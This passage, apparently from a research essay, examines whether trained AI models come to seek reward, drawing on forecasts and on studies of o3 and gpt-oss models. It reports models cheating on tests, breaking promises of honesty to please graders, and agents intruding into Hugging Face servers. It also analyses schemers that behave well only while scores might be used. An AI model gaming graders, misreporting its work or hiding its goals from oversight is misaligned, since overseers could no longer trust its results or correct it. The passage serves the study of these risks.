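The most serious objection to the efficiency argument is that, although training favours saving computation, a capable system saves too little by ignoring the reward to make up for the cases where proxies fail. In the experiment with gold and silver boxes, working out what earns reward can take 32 steps in an otherwise easy task. By contrast, a capable language model may spend hours on a task but often needs only a few sentences of reasoning to guess how the *grader*, the person or program that scores its work, will judge the result. For example, if a programming task comes with automated tests, the model can guess that it will score well if its code passes them.

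Suppose a model writes 200,000 tokens during a long task and uses 300 of them, or 0.15%, to think about what the grader will look for. Suppose also that a proxy succeeds in 98% of tasks, and that thinking about the grader prevents the other 2% of failures. Even if using those tokens lowered the model's success rate by 0.15 percentage points, the gain would be about 13 times the loss. The proxy would be the better option only if the model misjudged the grader in more than 1.85% of tasks. In a short task that needs only 400 tokens, the same 300 tokens would make the output 75% longer.

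Long tasks can still favour proxies when the score depends on many small choices. Suppose a model writes 200,000 tokens and makes 1,000 decisions. If it uses 150 tokens to trace each decision to the final score, that reasoning takes up three quarters of its output. A model can avoid most of this reasoning by thinking about the grader once, following rules of thumb, and thinking about the grader again when something looks wrong. The delivery agent works similarly when it heads for fuel by default and plans the whole trip only if the road is closed.

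### Heuristics under a goal that can overrule them

The objection therefore doesn't need a system that reasons about reward all the time. It needs one in which heuristics do the routine work and a calculation about reward can overrule them. Researchers call a system that does well in training because it is trying to score well a *training-gamer*. It could work like this:

1. In familiar situations, the system follows heuristics.
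2. A cue, such as a failing test or a strange instruction, prompts it to consider whether the heuristic will score well.
3. If it concludes that another action will score better, it takes that action.
4. If the same exception keeps coming up, training stores the response as a new heuristic, and the system no longer has to think about it.

Carlsmith gives reasons to expect some mixture of this kind. He contrasts "clean" goal-directedness, in which a system's goal is separate from the machinery that pursues it, with a "messy" kind that emerges from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires. People are somewhere in between. They can work out how to do a task they have never seen, but they also take a cookie from the jar without deciding to.

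As with search and stored rules, whether heuristics or explicit reasoning performs better depends on the range of tasks. A bond trader with good rules of thumb will often do better than one who reasons through every trade, though the same rules might fail in a cryptocurrency market. Carlsmith expects even somewhat superhuman AI systems to keep relying on heuristics to some extent, because every real system has limited resources and faces a limited variety of environments.

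He also points out that a system that behaves well only to gain power later must be able to drop its good habits when its calculation changes, so training can't have fixed them completely. This flexibility may take more goal-directedness than the training tasks require. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, adapts its play to many situations to win, but it would need to be far more goal-directed to win as part of a plan for gaining power. A system that seeks reward for its own sake doesn't need such a long-term plan, but it too must be able to drop its habits when its calculation changes.

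Such a calculation may not control the habits smoothly. Carlsmith notes that if a system's values and abilities are mixed together, it may do a task worse when it has only an indirect reason to do it, like the brick stacker who works only for pay. A system whose heuristics are directed by the goal of scoring well may then be worse at some tasks than one whose heuristics suit those tasks.

Another difficulty with the training-gamer model is that a goal that rarely overrules the heuristics also rarely affects the score, so training has few chances to shape it. If the goal overrules the heuristics in 1% of 100,000 training episodes, and "score well" and "do what the user wants" lead to different actions in 2% of those, only 20 episodes distinguish the two goals. Using a goal only as a fallback saves computation, but it doesn't determine what that goal is.

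### Whether varied tasks select for reward

A stronger version of the objection relies on the variety of training tasks. If training keeps putting a system in new situations, no fixed set of heuristics will cover them all, so the system needs a way to generate new ones that serve some goal. If that goal is a proxy for reward, pursuing it will score badly on some task, and training will change the system. On this view, with enough variety, only a system that explicitly aims at reward will stop needing correction.

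A made-up example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 50 proxies all work in the first few training tasks, and each new kind of task has an independent 5% chance of exposing any one of them. On average, about 18 proxies would be left after 20 new kinds of task, and 0.3 after 100. A system that works out the reward correctly would pass every time. A system that pursues the outcome the designers intended would also pass if the reward is accurate, but each task with faulty scoring would put it at a disadvantage.

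Adding exceptions to training can correct a proxy without discouraging reasoning about reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about systems that try to satisfy their graders. A system that correctly anticipates what its grader wants gets a high score, so training cannot penalize its reasons for trying to satisfy the grader.

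The argument from variety is weaker when applied to final goals. Suppose a system wants to collect resources and understands that training will change it if it scores badly. To keep its goal, it can work out what earns reward in each new task and do that. It then scores as well as a system that wants reward for its own sake, so selecting for high scores doesn't favour either of them. If it loses reward because it misunderstood the scoring, training may correct its beliefs about the scoring and leave its goal unchanged.

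The argument also assumes that training finds the better behaviour and rewards it, but a system only gets feedback on what it does. For example, a chess program might have a firm habit of protecting its king when its designers start rewarding it only for leaving the king exposed. If it does this by chance in one game in a million, it has only about a 10% chance of receiving the reward even once in the next 100,000 games. Without that reward, training has nothing to reinforce, and the old habit survives despite earning nothing. A program that explored more would discover the new reward sooner, so the result depends on how the system explores as well as on what its designers reward.

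### Whether reward can become a goal at all

Højmark and colleagues credit the AI safety researcher Alex Turner with the more basic reply that a model can consistently act in ways that earn high reward without reasoning about reward or having any concept of it. A training algorithm uses reward to strengthen whatever computation produced a successful action. That computation might have been about customers, fuel or tests, and the procedure does not require the policy to have reward as a goal.

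This is a good reply to the assumption that reward must become a system's goal because the training algorithm maximizes it, but it doesn't rule out that a system could develop that goal. Suppose a network with no memory repeatedly chooses between two levers, and the left one always pays out more often during training. The network will learn to choose left, and it will keep choosing left if somebody swaps the levers after training.

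Suppose the levers swap from time to time during training, and a second network receives its past choices and rewards as input. The same training algorithm can teach this network to detect a swap. Say the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and they swap with a probability of 1% after each pull. After a long run of rewards, the chance that the network has the wrong lever is about 1%. One pull without a reward raises it to 6%, a second to 21% and a third to 51%, so the network should change levers after the third. It can make this change with its parameters frozen, because it uses past rewards to work out which lever is more likely to give the next one.

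Whether a policy reasons about reward therefore depends on what it observes, how much it remembers and how often the source of reward changed during training. A language model rarely sees its reward as a number, but it can get much the same information from error messages, test results and instructions about how its work will be assessed.

Even the second network might not carry out this calculation. After a long run of payouts, the rule "switch after three failures in a row" leads to the same choice with much less computation. So training can turn reasoning about reward back into a heuristic, and an observer could not tell from the network's quick response to a swap which of the two it had learned.

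### Three forecasts from April 2025

Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, tried to put numbers on these possibilities. The forecast accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future of AI, and concerns an imagined system called Agent-3. Agent-3 can do the work of human research engineers and understands its own situation well. Its developers train it on a large variety of tasks, and the scoring is almost entirely automated.

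Kokotajlo's main argument for reward as a goal is that a smart system that understands its training will sometimes score lower if it aims at anything other than a high score. Training will then push it towards aiming for a high score. His reasons for doubt include that conflicts between the goals may be too rare in training to matter, that a proxy may be easier to learn, and that the reward doesn't determine what a system does in new situations. He adds that few people are obsessed with their own reinforcement, and that drug addicts are perhaps the closest example.

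His example of a proxy is a system that starts its training on thousands of computer games and comes to like making score counters go up. If somebody later added a counter to its messaging program at work, it might neglect its job to raise the number. The system would care about scores but not about the reward used to train it.

Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors on the scenario, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, each estimated the probability that a kind of goal would "feature prominently" in a true account of Agent-3's behaviour:

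| Kind of goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goals in the developers' written specification | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| An unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward or reinforcement | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies, or goals useful for many purposes | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Other goals | 50% | 90% | 50% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because a system can have several prominent goals. None of the three thought reward more likely than proxies, but their estimates for reward differed by a factor of ten, and they called themselves extremely uncertain. The numbers are best read as informed disagreement, and they predate most of the evidence described below.

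All three thought it at least 80% likely that the system would pursue different goals in different circumstances. In Kokotajlo's example, a system thinks of itself as following its written rules, but has persuaded itself that the best way to follow them is usually to do whatever gets reinforced. It obeys the rules only in the 5% of situations where they are explicit and unambiguous, and ignores them in the rest. This system routinely seeks reward but another goal can overrule that, which is the reverse of the training-gamer model.

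### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that follows a rule such as "finish the task" and one that works out what its grader wants will do the same thing as long as the grader rewards finishing the task. Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, found a way to separate them. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, and they measure it by changing those beliefs:

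1. They write a large set of artificial documents in which the grader prefers one kind of behaviour and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. They write a matching set with the preferences reversed.
3. They train one copy of the model on each set, so that the two copies hold opposite beliefs.
4. They give both copies the same task, which mentions neither preference, and compare what they do.

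Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be simpler, but a model may not believe it or may recognise that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues show a transcript in which GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code the way the user wanted.

One of their tasks forces a model to choose between keeping a promise of honesty to its supervisor and breaking the promise to complete the task. Three simple policies would behave as follows:

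| Policy | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Always complete the task | Breaks the promise | Breaks the promise |
| Do what the leadership wants | Keeps the promise | Breaks the promise |
| Do what the grader rewards | Breaks the promise | Keeps the promise |

Højmark and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different points in a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training. The later version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, in the direction that only the third policy predicts.

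A fixed habit of completing tasks can't explain this gap, because both copies would have the habit. The later model also often stated the choice explicitly in its written reasoning. Before it read the documents, it broke the promise at close to the 87% rate, so its usual behaviour looked like a habit of completing tasks. It became clear that the behaviour depended on a belief only after the model read the documents about a grader that rewards honesty.

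A second set of tests used preferences about programming style, such as whether to use double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the o3 versions sided more with the grader as training went on, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. When the documents set users against the company's leadership, with no grader involved, the gap changed comparatively little. Training therefore seems to have made the model more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to anything it learned from documents.

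These results are good evidence that capable models can reason about reward without being prompted, and that ordinary training can strengthen the tendency. They fit the objection, since the documents had already given the model the information it needed about the grader, and using it took very little computation. For the same reason, they don't show what the model would do if working out what the grader rewards were hard. One could test this by spreading the grader's preference over several documents that the model has to combine, and varying how many steps that takes. If the gap shrank as the number of steps grew, even in models that could answer direct questions about the preference, the computation needed for the reasoning would be a likely reason.

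The models' written reasoning is less clear evidence. In evaluations that targeted reward-seeking, two o3 versions reasoned explicitly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took an action aimed at the grader in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model took such an action without writing any reasoning about the grader. It may have reasoned without writing it down, or acted on a habit learned from graders in training. In a transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected as a striking example, a user asked for an odd number, but attached data revealed a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model decided to ignore the user.

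### Reward hacking and cheating

Many frontier models cheat on tests, for instance by writing code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers without solving the problem. It is tempting to conclude that these models want reward. *Reward hacking*, however, is a description of behaviour, and several motives can produce it. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a forum post, distinguishes three kinds of system that training might select:

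- *Fitness-seekers* want reward, or the influence after training that comes with it, for its own sake.
- *Schemers* want that influence as a means to some other long-term goal.
- *Kludges* have a collection of proxies that fit the training tasks, such as getting test cases to pass and telling users what they like to hear.

At their best, all three behave identically in training, including cheating whenever that increases reward, but they differ afterwards. A competent reward-seeker would look for new ways to get reward as they became available, while a kludge is unlikely to pursue unfamiliar strategies well. The efficiency argument predicts something close to a kludge, so cheating alone isn't evidence against that argument.

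In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, in programming environments where cheating earned reward. They tested it on programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so the model could pass only by cheating. On one set of these tasks, it cheated 3% of the time before the training and 38% afterwards. Versions of the model that had first learned a set of written principles, including one against ever gaming an evaluation, also learned to cheat, even when the training continued to reward following the principles.

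Either "get the tests to pass" or "find out what the grader checks and satisfy it" could explain that increase. Another test in the same study used tasks that involve no programming, with prompts that describe an easily exploited scoring method, such as counting words like "grateful" in a thank-you note. Training on programming tasks raised the original model's cheating here only slightly, and the versions that had learned the principles still cheated less than the original. A system that had learned to find and exploit the scoring method should have found these tasks easy to exploit. The result therefore fits a habit tied to programming somewhat better, although the original model already cheated often on these tasks, and the principles may have kept the other versions from cheating more.

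A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, gave a different result. Højmark and colleagues measured how strongly it responded to beliefs about its grader, before and after separate training that rewarded hacking. The average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. Learning to cheat seems to have made this model more responsive to graders' preferences in general. The two studies used different training and tests, so the contrast doesn't show that larger models learn to reason about reward while smaller ones learn habits. One could test this by training models of several sizes in the same environments and then changing their beliefs about the grader. A model with a habit of passing tests would keep targeting them after learning that the grader ignores tests and only reads the code.

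A related effect points in the same direction as the result for the larger model. Højmark and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and others (2025) in which training on open reward hacking made models behave worse on prompts unlike those in training. They say this happens because the models come to treat the grader's approval as separate from doing the task. *Inoculation prompting*, which tells the model during training that the developers want the hack, partly prevents the wider misbehaviour. If training taught only a reflex for passing tests, it would be hard to see why telling the model this would help. But the same training could also teach a model that it is the kind of system that breaks rules, which would spread misbehaviour without any reasoning about reward.

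Cheating has also become common enough to disturb the measurement of capabilities. METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier models, tried to estimate the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. It detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. R&D World reports three estimates that METR obtained by treating the cheating in different ways:

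| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | About 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement. The highest estimate is more than 23 times the lowest, so much of the model's apparent success depended on whether cheating counted as success. This shows how much cheating can affect a score, but not why the model cheated. It might have reasoned about how METR would score the task, or repeated methods that earned reward in training. If METR's scoring had differed visibly from the scoring in training, a model that reasons about reward would have changed how it cheated, while one acting on habit would have kept using methods that no longer worked.

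In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their scorer worked. Khursheed and colleagues add that the agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. A stored habit of passing tests isn't enough to find out how an unfamiliar scorer works. But training could have taught agents to inspect scorers as a useful first step, without giving them reward as a final goal.

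### Wanting reward for its own sake

Even clear reasoning about reward doesn't establish why a model seeks it. Højmark and colleagues distinguish *terminal* reward-seeking, in which a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake, from *instrumental* reward-seeking, in which it wants approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Their measurement doesn't separate the two, so the later o3 version may have had pleasing graders as a final goal or as a means to another goal.

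Instrumental and terminal reward-seekers should behave differently when approval stops being useful. Højmark and colleagues argue that an instrumental reward-seeker has no reason to satisfy a grader that can no longer affect what it cares about. If there is no grader, the approval a terminal reward-seeker wants is undefined, so its behaviour is hard to predict. Kokotajlo describes one possibility, a system that does whatever its training would have reinforced if training were still going on. Such a system would keep acting as if a grader were watching.

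Suppose that experimenters used documents to give copies of a model different beliefs about its grader. Four kinds of model might then respond like this:

| What the model believes | Habit of passing tests | Reward as a final goal | Reward as a means to keep its goals | Completing the user's task as a final goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The grader reads the code and ignores the tests | Still targets the tests | Writes for the grader | Writes for the grader | Does the task |
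| The grader gives scores, but nobody uses them | Still targets the tests | Still seeks a high score | Stops seeking a high score | Does the task |
| Nobody scores the work | Still targets the tests | Hard to predict | Pursues its other goals | Does the task |

The second row is the most useful for separating the two kinds of reward-seeker, but it is difficult to test. A model that seeks reward as a means will keep behaving well if it suspects that somebody may use the scores after all. Suppose it puts the probability of this at 5%, and that, by its own values, it would then lose 100 times as much by revealing its other goals as it would gain by pursuing them openly. The expected loss is five times the gain, so the model will continue to seek high scores, and an experimenter would wrongly conclude that it seeks reward for its own sake. The documents would have to lower the model's estimate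 below about 1% before its behaviour could reveal the difference.
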